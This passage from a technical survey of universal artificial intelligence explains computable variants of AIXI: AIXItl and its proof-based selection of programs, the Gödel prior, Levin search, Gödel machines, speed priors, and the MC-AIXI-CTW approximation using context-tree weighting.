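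*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, describing an agent as a finite machine running inside a universal environment. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. The environment always has more capacity than the agent, so the agent may have no room for a complete model of it. The paper gives the agent a different goal, to keep its behavior complex but predictable from its own past. An agent does worse by this measure if it stops learning, and its capacity limits how well it can do.

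## AIXItl: choosing among bounded programs by proof

AIXItl is a computable agent that in each cycle follows one program from a large but finite set. Each program has at most $l$ bits, runs for at most $t$ steps per cycle, and prints an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl keeps only programs for which it has found a proof that they never overestimate this reward, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter's theorem guarantees that no program within the same limits and with a short enough proof gives a higher estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that AIXItl collects more reward.

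### Limiting the environments

Hutter first considered a simpler way to make AIXI computable, which keeps its formula but uses fewer environments. The bounded mixture contains only environments $\rho$ whose programs have at most $l$ bits and compute their probabilities within $t$ steps:

$$\xi^{tl}(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\ t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}).$$

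If the true environment lies within these limits, the bounded mixture dominates it and learns to predict it. Hutter thinks many problems qualify, such as classifying examples or minimizing a function that is quick to compute. A skilled game opponent or the chemistry of large biological molecules may take much longer to compute.

To choose an action, the agent still has to work through the tree of possible futures. With $|A|$ actions, $|E|$ percepts and a horizon of $h$ cycles, this takes on the order of

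$$(|A|\,|E|)^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$$

steps per cycle. A planner that knew the environment and searched the same tree would need about $(|A|\,|E|)^h\cdot t$ steps. Not knowing the environment therefore costs a factor of $2^l$, and in return Hutter expects the agent to outperform every planner that relies on a single environment from the mixture.

But such planners are easy to beat. If each side in a chess game has about 30 legal moves, a planner that can examine a billion positions looks only three moves ahead for each side, because $900^3$ is 729 million. Hutter's comparison doesn't cover good chess programs, which skip most lines of play and use rules of thumb to judge positions. Hutter concludes that the agent would be useless in practice even if the factor of $2^l$ didn't matter.

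The bounded mixture is more useful for prediction, where the horizon is one cycle and there is no tree to search. For binary sequences, it covers all predictors that have at most $l$ bits, take at most $t/2$ steps and start each prediction from scratch. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) therefore describes time-limited mixtures as suitable for sequence prediction but not for AIXI.

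Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, describes AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of environment programs. This description fits the bounded mixture, but Hutter's AIXItl applies the limits to policies. Katayama objects that designers may not know beforehand how long a description of the world has to be, and proposes UCAI, an agent with no length limit. UCAI's environments are programs in a language in which every program stops, such as a typed lambda calculus, so it needs no time limit either. Such a language can express any Turing machine with a time limit, but not every computable function.

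UCAI can calculate the value of an action to any accuracy because all its programs eventually give an answer. For example, if the rewards add up to at most 1, and the programs it has run so far carry 99.9% of the prior weight, the others can change the value by at most 0.001. Exact ties between actions are still a problem, as they are for AIXI, but Katayama avoids them with probability 1 by randomizing the last digits of the prior weights. UCAI still searches the whole tree of futures, so it would be as slow at chess as any other brute-force planner.

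### Programs that estimate their own reward

Hutter therefore turned from environments to policies. Suppose some program of $l$ bits acts intelligently and takes at most $t$ steps per cycle. An agent that runs every program within these limits will run this one too, even though nobody knows which one it is. Ideally, the agent would also take only $t$ steps per cycle, but Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, just as no computable predictor works for all computable sources. The realistic goal is an agent that takes $c\cdot t$ steps, where $c$ is about $2^l$.

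The candidates can work in any way that fits the limits. A chess program, for example, could ignore most lines of play or reuse calculations from earlier cycles. The planners above start from scratch in every cycle, but Hutter thinks that probably no AI system of practical interest does.

In the bounded mixture, all environments contribute to each decision in proportion to their weights. AIXItl instead follows a single program in each cycle, so it needs a way to identify the best one. The ideal measure would be the program's expected future reward under the universal mixture. After history $h$ in cycle $k$, this is

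$$V_\xi^p(h) = \sum_{q\ \text{fits}\ h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr),$$

where the rewards are those that policy $p$ would get from environment $q$. As in the AIXI formula, Hutter doesn't divide by the total weight. But $V_\xi^p$ is uncomputable, so AIXItl can't use it to rank the programs.

Hutter's solution is to consider programs that print an estimate $w_k$ of their own value along with each action. If AIXItl simply trusted these numbers, a program of a few lines that always pressed the left button and printed $w = 1{,}000{,}000$ would beat any program with an accurate estimate. Hutter therefore requires each program to be a valid approximation, which means that its estimate never exceeds its true value:

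$$\mathrm{VA}(p) \iff w_k \le V_\xi^p(h)\ \text{ for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } h.$$

The condition allows underestimates. A program that always prints 0 is valid if rewards are never negative, whatever it does.

A program can keep its estimate valid by counting only rewards it has confirmed. It runs some environment programs for a while, finds those that reproduce the history, simulates its own policy in them and adds up the weighted rewards. AIXItl needs rewards that are never negative because otherwise an environment the program hasn't examined could lower the total, making the partial sum an overestimate. Katayama notes that AIXI doesn't need this assumption.

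Hutter argues that, given enough time, programs with provably valid estimates can come as close as one likes to the best possible value. His argument relies on this value being lower semicomputable. Program $p_i$ in his list approximates the value from below for $i$ steps, then prints its estimate and the corresponding action. The number of steps needed to get close may differ from cycle to cycle, but AIXItl can switch programs every cycle.

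A program can also check itself. In each cycle, it tries to prove that its estimate is valid for the current history, and prints 0 instead if it finds no proof. A proof that this program is valid only has to show that the program always makes this check.

Each program also receives the actions AIXItl has actually taken, so its input is the complete history of actions and percepts. These actions may differ from the ones the program selected. For example, a program may select left in cycle 1 while AIXItl follows another program and presses right. Hutter doesn't discard such programs, because one of them may have the best plan from then on.

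### The algorithm step by step

In a formal logic system, a proof is a list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by a fixed rule. A computer can check such a proof even if nobody knew how to find it. AIXItl finds its proofs by trying every bit string of a given length $l_P$.

The first three steps happen only once:

1. Go through all $2^{l_P}$ strings of $l_P$ bits and check whether each one encodes a proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ for some program $p$. Keep the programs for which it does.
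2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that each has $t$ steps per cycle. If a program hasn't finished by then, stop it, set its estimate to 0 and let it print an arbitrary action.

AIXItl then repeats the following steps in every cycle:

4. Give each program the latest action and percept, and let it continue its calculation from the previous cycle.
5. Find the program with the highest estimate.
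6. Take the action that this program printed.
7. Receive the next percept from the environment.

AIXItl keeps a program only if it finds a proof that the program is valid. This way it doesn't have to decide whether each program is valid, which might be impossible. As long as the logic system proves nothing false, every program that remains after step 2 is valid.

### One cycle with three programs

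The earlier example with actions A and B shows how the selection works. Both environments give a reward of 0.5 for A, but B gives 0 in $q_1$ (weight 1/2) and 1 in $q_2$ (weight 1/4). Suppose that these are the only two environments in the mixture and that the agent acts for three cycles. Three programs print the following estimates in cycle 1:

| Program | Action | Estimate $w$ | True value | Is there a proof? |
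|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | B | 3 | 0.75 | No, because it overestimates |
| Always A | A | 1.125 | 1.125 | Yes |
| B once, then whichever is better | B | 0.75 | 1.25 | Yes |

The first program calculates its estimates as if B always gave a reward of 1, without using the weights. An agent that trusted all the estimates would follow this program. If $q_1$ is the true environment, B gives no reward, but the program keeps printing high estimates, so the agent presses B three times and receives a total reward of 0.

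AIXItl excludes this program in step 1 and compares the other two. The third program has the highest true value, $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 3 = 1.25$, but it had time to examine only $q_2$, so it can confirm only $\tfrac14\cdot 3 = 0.75$. "Always A" examined both environments and confirmed $\tfrac34\cdot 1.5 = 1.125$. AIXItl therefore takes action A, although trying B would be better.

If $t$ is larger, the third program may have time to examine $q_1$ as well. Its estimate then rises to 1.25, and AIXItl takes action B, as AIXI would.

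### The theorem and its costs

Hutter calls program $p$ effectively at least as intelligent as program $p'$, written $p \succeq^c p'$, if the estimate from $p$ is at least as high as the estimate from $p'$ in every cycle and after every history. Many pairs of programs cannot be ranked, because each gives the higher estimate in some situations. The comparison is meaningful only for valid programs, since otherwise a program that always printed an estimate of a million would rank near the top.

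The theorem states that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as every program $p$ that has at most $l$ bits, needs at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ with at most $l_P$ bits. This holds because step 1 finds $p$, steps 2 and 3 leave it unchanged, and AIXItl always uses the highest estimate among the programs it runs.

Hutter gives the following costs, apart from constant factors:

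| Quantity | Order of magnitude | With $l = 100$, $l_P = 1{,}000$ and $t = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | $\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P)$ | about 37 bits, plus a constant |
| Set-up | $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps | about $10^{307}$ steps |
| Each cycle | $2^l\cdot t$ steps | about $10^{36}$ steps |

AIXItl's own program is short because it only has to contain the search procedure and the three limits. The set-up takes so long because there are $2^{l_P}$ strings to check, and checking each one takes about $l_P^2$ steps. In each cycle AIXItl may have to run about $10^{30}$ programs, which would take about 40 billion years at $10^{18}$ steps per second.

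These limits are also small for any practical purpose. A hundred bits can encode about a dozen characters of text, and a thousand bits can encode 125. A proof of $\mathrm{VA}(p)$ must include a description of $p$, so $l_P$ must be larger than $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. The set-up then takes longer than all the cycles in any realistic lifetime. With the numbers in the table, AIXItl would have to run for about $10^{271}$ cycles before they had taken as long in total as the set-up.

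In 2000, Hutter was optimistic that a direct implementation might work in toy environments such as the prisoner's dilemma, because researchers had successfully used Levin search, which has the same factor of $2^l$. By 2003, he wrote that this was possible "at best".

### In what sense AIXItl is superior

Looks and Goertzel took their claim that AIXItl is superior almost word for word from Hutter. In the abstract of his December 2000 paper, Hutter called the agent "superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent", and the phrase also appears on the web page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In the abstract of the 2003 paper, he replaced "space" with "length" and added that AIXItl is "effectively more intelligent".

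Both changes matter. The algorithm doesn't limit memory, and a 100-bit program can fill a million squares of tape in a million steps. The word "other" is also misleading, because AIXItl itself exceeds the time limit.

"Effectively" refers to the order based on estimates. In the example with three programs, AIXItl ranks first in that order even though the policy it follows has a lower true value than the one it rejects. Even the true value is only the policy's expected reward under the universal mixture, and the actual environment may give much less reward.

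An estimate also doesn't guarantee that AIXItl itself will receive that much reward. Suppose program P has a plan worth 10 and proves this in cycle 1, so AIXItl follows it. In cycle 2, the rest of the plan is still worth 10, but P can confirm only 1 within the time limit. Program Q is worth 2 and can confirm all of it, so AIXItl switches to Q and can then expect only 2. Both programs were valid throughout, and AIXItl followed the program with the highest estimate in each cycle, as the theorem requires.

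The time limit causes a similar problem. The proof in step 1 applies to the original program, but AIXItl runs the modified one. If the modified program runs out of time in a later cycle, it takes an arbitrary action that may ruin the plan, in which case its earlier estimates were too high.

### Good programs that AIXItl doesn't follow

A program may choose excellent actions without being able to show how good they are. For instance, a chess program might find strong moves by comparing the position with thousands of stored games, but have no way to calculate a lower limit on its expected reward. If the program prints a high estimate, AIXItl finds no proof that the estimate is valid and excludes the program. If it prints 0, AIXItl runs it but prefers any program with a positive estimate.

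Hutter doubts that finding good actions can be completely separate from justifying them, at least for sufficiently complex tasks. People also think of several actions, estimate their consequences and choose the action that seems best. But Hutter concedes that a program's reasons for an action may not yield a good estimate of $V_\xi^p$ within a reasonable time. This gap is serious because a reason to prefer one move to another need not provide any figure for the total reward over the rest of the agent's life.

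Other programs have valid estimates but no proof within the length limit $l_P$. If $l_P$ is 1,000 bits and the shortest proof has 1,001, AIXItl excludes the program. Raising the limit by one bit would include it but double the set-up time. Some valid programs have no proof at all, because every consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Hutter lists both cases as limitations and offers no remedy.

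In a single long task, AIXItl may also interrupt a plan that no other program can finish. Hutter compares switching programs mid-plan to taking over someone else's chess game, which is usually difficult. He expects no problem in environments made up of independent episodes, like a series of separate games, because replacing a player between games is easy. There may also be no problem in environments whose parts are only loosely connected.

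These limitations also apply to Hutter's broadest claim for the theorem, that AIXItl is roughly a computable solution to the problems of AI, if one exists. By this claim, if some program outperforms humans, AIXItl will too, within the same time up to a very large constant factor. But this follows only if that program, or an equally good one within the limits, can prove that its actions are worth more than those of its rivals.

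### The proof system is another choice of language

Like AIXI, AIXItl depends on a universal machine, but it also depends on a system of axioms and rules for its proofs. Looks and Goertzel maintain that the language of the proofs matters as little as the programming language, but Leike found a universal machine for which AIXItl can't verify any program.

Leike's construction uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let $q$ be a program that lists all the consequences of these axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, $q$ never stops. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic can't prove that $q$ never stops.

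Given an ordinary universal machine $U$, we can define a machine $U'$ that first runs $q$ for $k$ steps in cycle $k$. If $q$ stops, $U'$ prints an estimate of 2. Otherwise, it runs the given program as $U$ would. Leike scales the rewards so that no policy can have a value above 1.

Peano arithmetic can prove that if $q$ ever stopped, every program on $U'$ would print an estimate that is too high. A proof that some program is valid would therefore also prove that $q$ never stops, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. So AIXItl can't verify any program as valid, however large $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ are, not even one that always prints an estimate of 0. Leike calls the resulting weights the Gödel prior.

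Since $q$ never stops, every program prints the same output on $U'$ as on $U$. Kolmogorov complexities, $M$ and AIXI are therefore the same on both machines, and the constant in the invariance theorem is zero. But AIXItl has no program to follow on $U'$, because what it can prove depends on how the machine is described.

The Gödel prior shows that the choice of machine and proof system can make a lasting difference. But this machine is contrived, like the dogmatic prior, so the result doesn't show that AIXItl would fail on an ordinary one. A stronger system that proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic would remove the obstacle, but Leike's argument can be repeated, with a different machine, for any other system that can't prove its own consistency.

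AIXItl also inherits AIXI's problems with bad priors, because its estimates refer to the same universal mixture. Suppose a dogmatic prior gives high weight to environments where reward stays low once the agent presses the right button. Then no valid proof can support a high estimate for a program that presses it. More computing time doesn't help, because the program's true value under that mixture is low.

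### Does AIXItl approach AIXI?

In the December 2000 paper, Hutter states that AIXItl converges to AIXI's behavior as $t$ and $l$ increase. He later wrote more cautiously that the proof length $l_P$ must increase too, and that AIXItl's behavior should then converge to AIXI's "in some sense". The Gödel prior shows that this convergence can't hold for every combination of machine and proof system.

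Leike considers AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and recommends the more direct method of approximating the limit-computable, $\varepsilon$-optimal version of AIXI until time runs out. The resulting agent is also computable and needs no proofs. Unlike AIXItl, it is certain to approach AIXI's value, to within $\varepsilon$, as its computing time grows.

Proofs can, however, replace long calculations, an advantage that Leike doesn't discuss. Hutter's example is the digits of π, which a short program may compute slowly and a longer one quickly. Suppose an environment gives a reward for naming the next digit, and its shortest program has 100 bits but is extremely slow. A faster program for the same environment has 150 bits, so it has only $2^{-50}$ times the weight. A policy can calculate the digits by the fast method and prove that both programs produce the same ones. It can then include the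 slow program's weight in its estimate without running it, whereas an approximation that only runs environment programs has to wait for the slow one.

In this way, AIXItl can also move work from the cycles to the set-up. In the earlier code-breaking example, a program needs only one of the RSA key's two prime factors, each about 1,024 bits long. If $l$ is slightly larger than this, one of the candidate programs contains the factor and can decrypt each message quickly. In theory, AIXItl could identify this program once and use it in every later cycle. But there are more than $10^{308}$ candidates, and Hutter acknowledges that no practical set-up time would be enough.

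Hutter regards AIXItl as a first step and suggests searching for programs and proofs with better methods than trying every string, such as genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers. Removing the factor of $2^l$ without giving up universality would almost certainly be very difficult, and Hutter's own theoretical solution replaces it with an even larger fixed amount of computation time. Hutter admits that this seems to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level", but considers reducing the problem to questions about computation to be progress.

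## Other ways to limit computing time

AIXItl runs each candidate program for up to $t$ steps, which takes about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle. Other methods spend less time on long programs, search for proofs that a program is fast, or lower the weight of slow programs. Each is faster at some tasks but less general than AIXI.

### Levin search

Levin search works on problems whose answers are quick to check. It goes back to a two-page paper Leonid Levin published in 1973. Given $x$, the task is to find a $y$ with $g(y)=x$, where $g$ is easy to compute. For example, $x$ could be a large number, $y$ a pair of factors and $g$ multiplication. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program $p$ a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the total time, and stops when one prints an answer that passes the check. The shares add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality.

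Suppose $p$ needs $T_p$ steps to find an answer and check it. After $S$ steps in total, $p$ has had $2^{-\ell(p)}S$ steps, so it finishes when $S$ reaches $2^{\ell(p)}T_p$. Another program may succeed sooner. For every program $p$ that solves the problem, the search therefore takes at most

$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot T_p$$

steps, the bound given by Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

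Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) describes a version for computers that run one program at a time. It works in phases with time limits $T$ of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each phase starts every program afresh and runs it for at most $2^{-\ell(p)}T$ steps. If a 20-bit program solves a problem in 1,000 steps, including the check, the bound above is about 1.05 billion steps. The program first gets enough time in the phase with $T = 2^{30}$, when its share is 1,024 steps. All phases through that one take fewer than $2^{31}$ steps in total, or about two seconds at a billion steps per second. If the shortest such program had 40 bits, the search could take 26 days.

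One extra bit of length costs as much as doubling the running time. In the example, a 10-bit program that takes a million steps would succeed in the same phase as the 20-bit one. Levin's time-penalised complexity measures this combined cost:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\bigl\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\bigr\},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print $x$. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has a cost of 29.97. Unlike $K(x)$, $Kt(x)$ is computable, because any program that runs for long enough eventually costs more than one that simply contains $x$.

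Levin search needs no limits on program length or running time, and for any fixed program the factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ does not grow with the size of the problem. But the factor is about $10^{1000}$ for a 415-byte program. The method also works only on problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, which excludes most of what an agent does. Schmidhuber points out that testing a single way of behaving could take an agent's entire life.

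Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) reduces the factor by reusing earlier solutions. It spends half its time on programs that begin with its most recent solution and half on programs that start from scratch, and new programs can call or edit old ones. In one experiment, OOPS took about 0.3 days on a personal computer to find a program that prints $k$ 1s followed by $k$ 2s. Within a few more days, it used parts of that program to find a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has more than a billion moves, but the program that generates them is short. Schmidhuber had given OOPS a language with instructions for recursion and for moving disks, so the result also depended on a good choice of language.

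### Searching for proofs of speed

Hutter's fastest-algorithm construction doesn't need a quick check. It starts with a formal specification of a function, such as a slow program $p^*$ that computes it, and looks for faster programs that provably do the same. For a given input $x$, it runs three procedures at once:

- Procedure A, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in order of length. It records every program $p$ for which it finds a proof that $p$ computes the same function as $p^*$ and takes at most $t_p(x)$ steps.
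- Procedure B, also with 10%, calculates these time bounds for the current input. Each gets a share $2^{-\ell(p)-\ell(t_p)}$ of B's time.
- Procedure C, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest time bound so far for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. It starts afresh each time, with a faster program if B has found one.

Hutter proves that for every such program $p$ the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

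where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$. The constants are

$$d_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(\mathrm{proof})+1}\cdot O\bigl(\ell(\mathrm{proof})^2\bigr).$$

The factor of 5 arises because C may need up to $4t_p(x)$ steps, including restarts, and gets only 80% of the time. Schmidhuber gives the factor as $1+\varepsilon$, but Hutter could reduce it only to slightly more than 4.

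The exponential factor now applies only to calculating the time bound, which is often quick. For example, Volker Strassen's method for multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes on the order of $n^{2.81}$ operations, and calculating that number takes only about $\log^2 n$ steps. If a program has no easily calculated bound, its actual running time can serve as the bound, but then the whole running time is multiplied by $5+d_p$.

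Most of the computing time now comes from $c_p$, which doesn't depend on the input. For a proof of 1,000 bits, $c_p$ is about $10^{309}$ steps, ignoring a constant factor. Suppose a 100-bit program takes $N$ steps on a problem that suits both methods. Levin search needs at most about $10^{30}N$ steps, so Hutter's bound is lower only if $N$ is greater than about $10^{279}$.

The construction covers any well-specified function, but it excludes fast, correct programs that have no proof of their speed and correctness. It has to exclude some programs, because Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. Any program that solves such a problem can be replaced by a much faster one.

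Hutter also shows that a program can be close to the shortest and still meet the time bound above. If $p^*$ is the shortest program that provably computes a function, adding the three procedures lengthens it by only a fixed number of bits. This doesn't help on inputs of ordinary size, where $c_p$ is larger than the rest of the bound. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that when time is limited, producing an output may require a description much longer than the shortest one.

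### Gödel machines

Hutter's construction isn't an agent, and it can't improve its own proof search. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposes an agent that can rewrite all of its software. It starts with any program for choosing actions, plus a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever the designer assumes about the environment. The proof searcher tests programs that print proofs, and divides its time among them as Levin search does. It looks for a new program and a proof that

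$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the present software}),$$

where $u$ is usually the expected future reward. When it finds them, the machine switches.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. Keeping the present software includes continuing the search, so its value includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite is worth 60, but continuing to search is worth 70 because the search will probably find a better one. The inequality is then false, so the machine keeps searching. The theorem follows almost directly from this definition. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it compares switching only with keeping the present software, not with running the best possible program.

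A Gödel machine could even start with AIXItl as its program for choosing actions. Suppose it is best to press a lever repeatedly. AIXItl would first spend its enormous set-up time checking proofs. With suitable axioms, the Gödel machine could find a short proof that it is better to stop the set-up and press the lever, and would then replace AIXItl.

The design sets no fixed limits on program length or running time, but it gives no useful limit on the time before the first rewrite. Until then, the proof search has the same kind of exponential factor as Levin search. The machine may never find a rewrite, and it ignores improvements it can't prove. People often adopt a faster program because it did well in tests, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that without such a proof "humans cannot do much either". His own earlier self-modifying systems also kept changes based on measured rewards.

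### Speed priors

The prior can also account for computing time. In 2002, Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which assumes that the total probability of all data that no program can compute within time $t$ is at most inversely proportional to $t$. This is a substantial assumption about the world. Schmidhuber inferred from it, for example, that large quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take too much computation.

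Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Schmidhuber's version, $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, replaces $2^{-\ell(p)}$ with $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ and is otherwise the same up to a constant factor. In $M$, a 10-bit program that takes a million steps has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps. In $S_{Kt}$ the two have about the same weight, and in $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ the shorter one again has about 1,000 times as much.

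Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. It contributes $2^{-100}/n^2$ to $S_{Kt}(x_{1:n})$. By the same argument as for $M$, the number of wrong bets is at most $100+2\log_2 n$. This bound is about 140 for a million bits and 180 for a trillion, while the bound for $M$ is 100 for any length.

For random sources, Filan and colleagues limit the extra loss of $S_{Kt}$, compared with someone who knows the source, to

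$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}D_n}, \qquad D_n=O(\log n).$$

This holds if a program can calculate the source's probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of $n$. The formula is like the one for $M$, but with a slowly growing $D_n$ in place of the constant. The proof doesn't work for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, which also double-counts the random bits a program reads.

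| | $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a sequence computable in polynomial time | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ |
| Extra loss on random sources | No useful limit known | The formula above |
| Time to approximate the probability of any $n$-bit string | $2^{O(n)}$ | $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ |
| The same along a sequence computable in polynomial time | Polynomial | $2^{n^{O(1)}}$ |

Both methods use the phases of Levin search. After $k$ phases, the missing weight is at most $2^{-k}$ for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$. The known bound for $S_{Kt}$ is weaker, about $2/k$, because many long programs may still contribute.

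Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If $S_{Kt}$ were, Putnam's construction would produce, in polynomial time, a sequence on which $S_{Kt}$ predicts every bit incorrectly. This is a contradiction, because $S_{Kt}$ can make only about $\log n$ errors on sequences computable in polynomial time.

Speed priors therefore become computable by giving up a useful guarantee for slow sources. If the fastest program for a sequence takes $2^n$ steps, the limit on errors is greater than $n$. A predictor that Vladimir Vovk described in 1989 does run in polynomial time, but its designer must choose a time limit in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover slower sources.

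### Efficient prediction and one-way functions

Cryptography suggests that no efficient predictor can learn every efficiently generated source. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, and multiplying two large primes may be one. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they do, so do pseudorandom generators. These stretch a short random key into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips.

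If the generator's code has 1,000 bits and the key has 256, a program of about 1,256 bits prints the whole sequence, so $M$ makes at most about 1,256 wrong predictions. An efficient predictor with a similar guarantee would break the generator, because it could tell the sequence from coin flips, on which it would be wrong half the time. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), even much weaker forms of efficient learning would rule out one-way functions. This is compatible with the success of trained neural networks, because nobody has shown that they can learn every efficiently generated source.

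Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved in 2026 that if a program could efficiently estimate this length for every string, efficient universal prediction would be possible. Such a program would therefore rule out one-way functions.

The main difficulty in the proof is that conditioning on the whole history can take exponential time, so the predictor divides the history into blocks. It gives the earlier blocks to the candidate programs as free input and conditions only on the part of the current block it has already seen. This makes the calculation efficient at most positions.

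The predictor needs many more observations than Solomonoff's. Suppose an $s$-bit program generates the data in units of $n$ bits, and the predicted distribution of the next unit must be within 0.1 of the true one at 90% of positions. Without a time limit, about $1{,}000\,s$ units are enough, ignoring constant factors. Hirahara and Nanashima's general theorem requires about $10^{11}n^2s$ units, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Goldberg and colleagues ask whether the smaller number could be enough for an efficient predictor.

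### Sampling instead of estimating

One can easily draw a random string from a time-bounded universal distribution by flipping coins to get a program, running it for a limited time and taking its output. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) uses this to learn labels without having to predict the data. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees an item, guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the correct label. Any process that a program can simulate within a known polynomial time limit may generate the items. The labels must follow a fixed rule from a class that the designer chooses.

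The difficulty depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "1 if the number is above a threshold, otherwise 0" have $d=1$. If an opponent chooses the numbers, even this class is unlearnable, because the opponent can always pick a number between the highest number labelled 0 so far and the lowest labelled 1. The restriction to efficient processes rules out such opponents, as long as the labelling rule is fixed in advance.

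The learner draws $N$ complete sequences of items from the universal simulator. Its expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times

$$d\log T+\frac{dT}{N}+d\,D+\frac{T\,D}{\log(1+N/T)},$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy between the true process and the simulator. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity limits $D$, so simpler processes are easier. The algorithm takes polynomial time for a fixed $d$, given a procedure that finds a rule consistent with the labels so far. The fraction of mistakes approaches 0 as $T$ grows, and Voitovych and colleagues compare this guarantee to Levin search.

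But progress can be extremely slow. If $D=100$ and $N=T^2$, then, ignoring the constant, the last term falls below 10% of $T$ only when $T$ exceeds about $10^{301}$. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off between samples and mistakes is essentially unavoidable for learners that can only draw complete sequences.

A simulator that can continue a given history would give a much better guarantee. The learner would make at most about $\sqrt{dT(1+D)}$ more mistakes than the best rule in the class, even if no rule in the class fits the labels exactly. That is 1% of a million rounds if $d=1$ and $D=100$. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient program can continue histories for the universal simulator. Voitovych and colleagues can do it for narrower families, such as linear systems with random noise, so a designer who wants the better guarantee again has to choose what kinds of process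 the learner should expect.

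## Approximations that have been built and tested

Researchers have run approximations of AIXI and algorithmic probability only by replacing the class of all programs with a much smaller one. MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent from about 2010, uses only trees that predict the next bit from the last few dozen bits. A 2022 version lets the trees use yes-or-no questions about the history instead. A later approach trains neural networks on the output of random programs. These systems learned a range of small tasks, but none keeps the guarantee for every computable source.

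### Trees in place of programs

AIXI combines a mixture over all programs with an exhaustive search of possible futures. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) replaces both parts with methods that run on a workstation. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses prediction suffix trees as hypotheses. The agent follows a tree's branches according to the most recent bits of the history, starting with the last one, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf gives the probability that the next bit is 1. For example, a tree with three leaves might have one leaf for whenever the last bit was 1 and two for when it was 0, with the bit before it deciding between them.

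The prior favours small trees. A tree's code lists its nodes from the top, with a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth $D$ need no symbol, because they can't branch. If $D$ is 3, the tree with three leaves has the code 10100, so its weight is $2^{-5}$, or 1/32. The code length plays the role that program length plays in AIXI.

Each leaf learns its probability by counting. After $n_0$ zeros and $n_1$ ones, it gives a 1 the probability

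$$\frac{n_1+\tfrac12}{n_0+n_1+1}.$$

There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, and more than 200 billion of depth 6 or less, so the agent can't run them one by one. Context-tree weighting, a data compression method from 1995, calculates the exact weighted sum over all of them with a single tree of counts. Let $P_{\mathrm{KT}}(s)$ be the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that have followed the context $s$. Every node below the maximum depth then combines two possibilities, that the tree stops at this node or that it branches:

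$$P_w(s)=\tfrac12 P_{\mathrm{KT}}(s)+\tfrac12 P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s).$$

At the maximum depth, $P_w(s)$ is simply $P_{\mathrm{KT}}(s)$.

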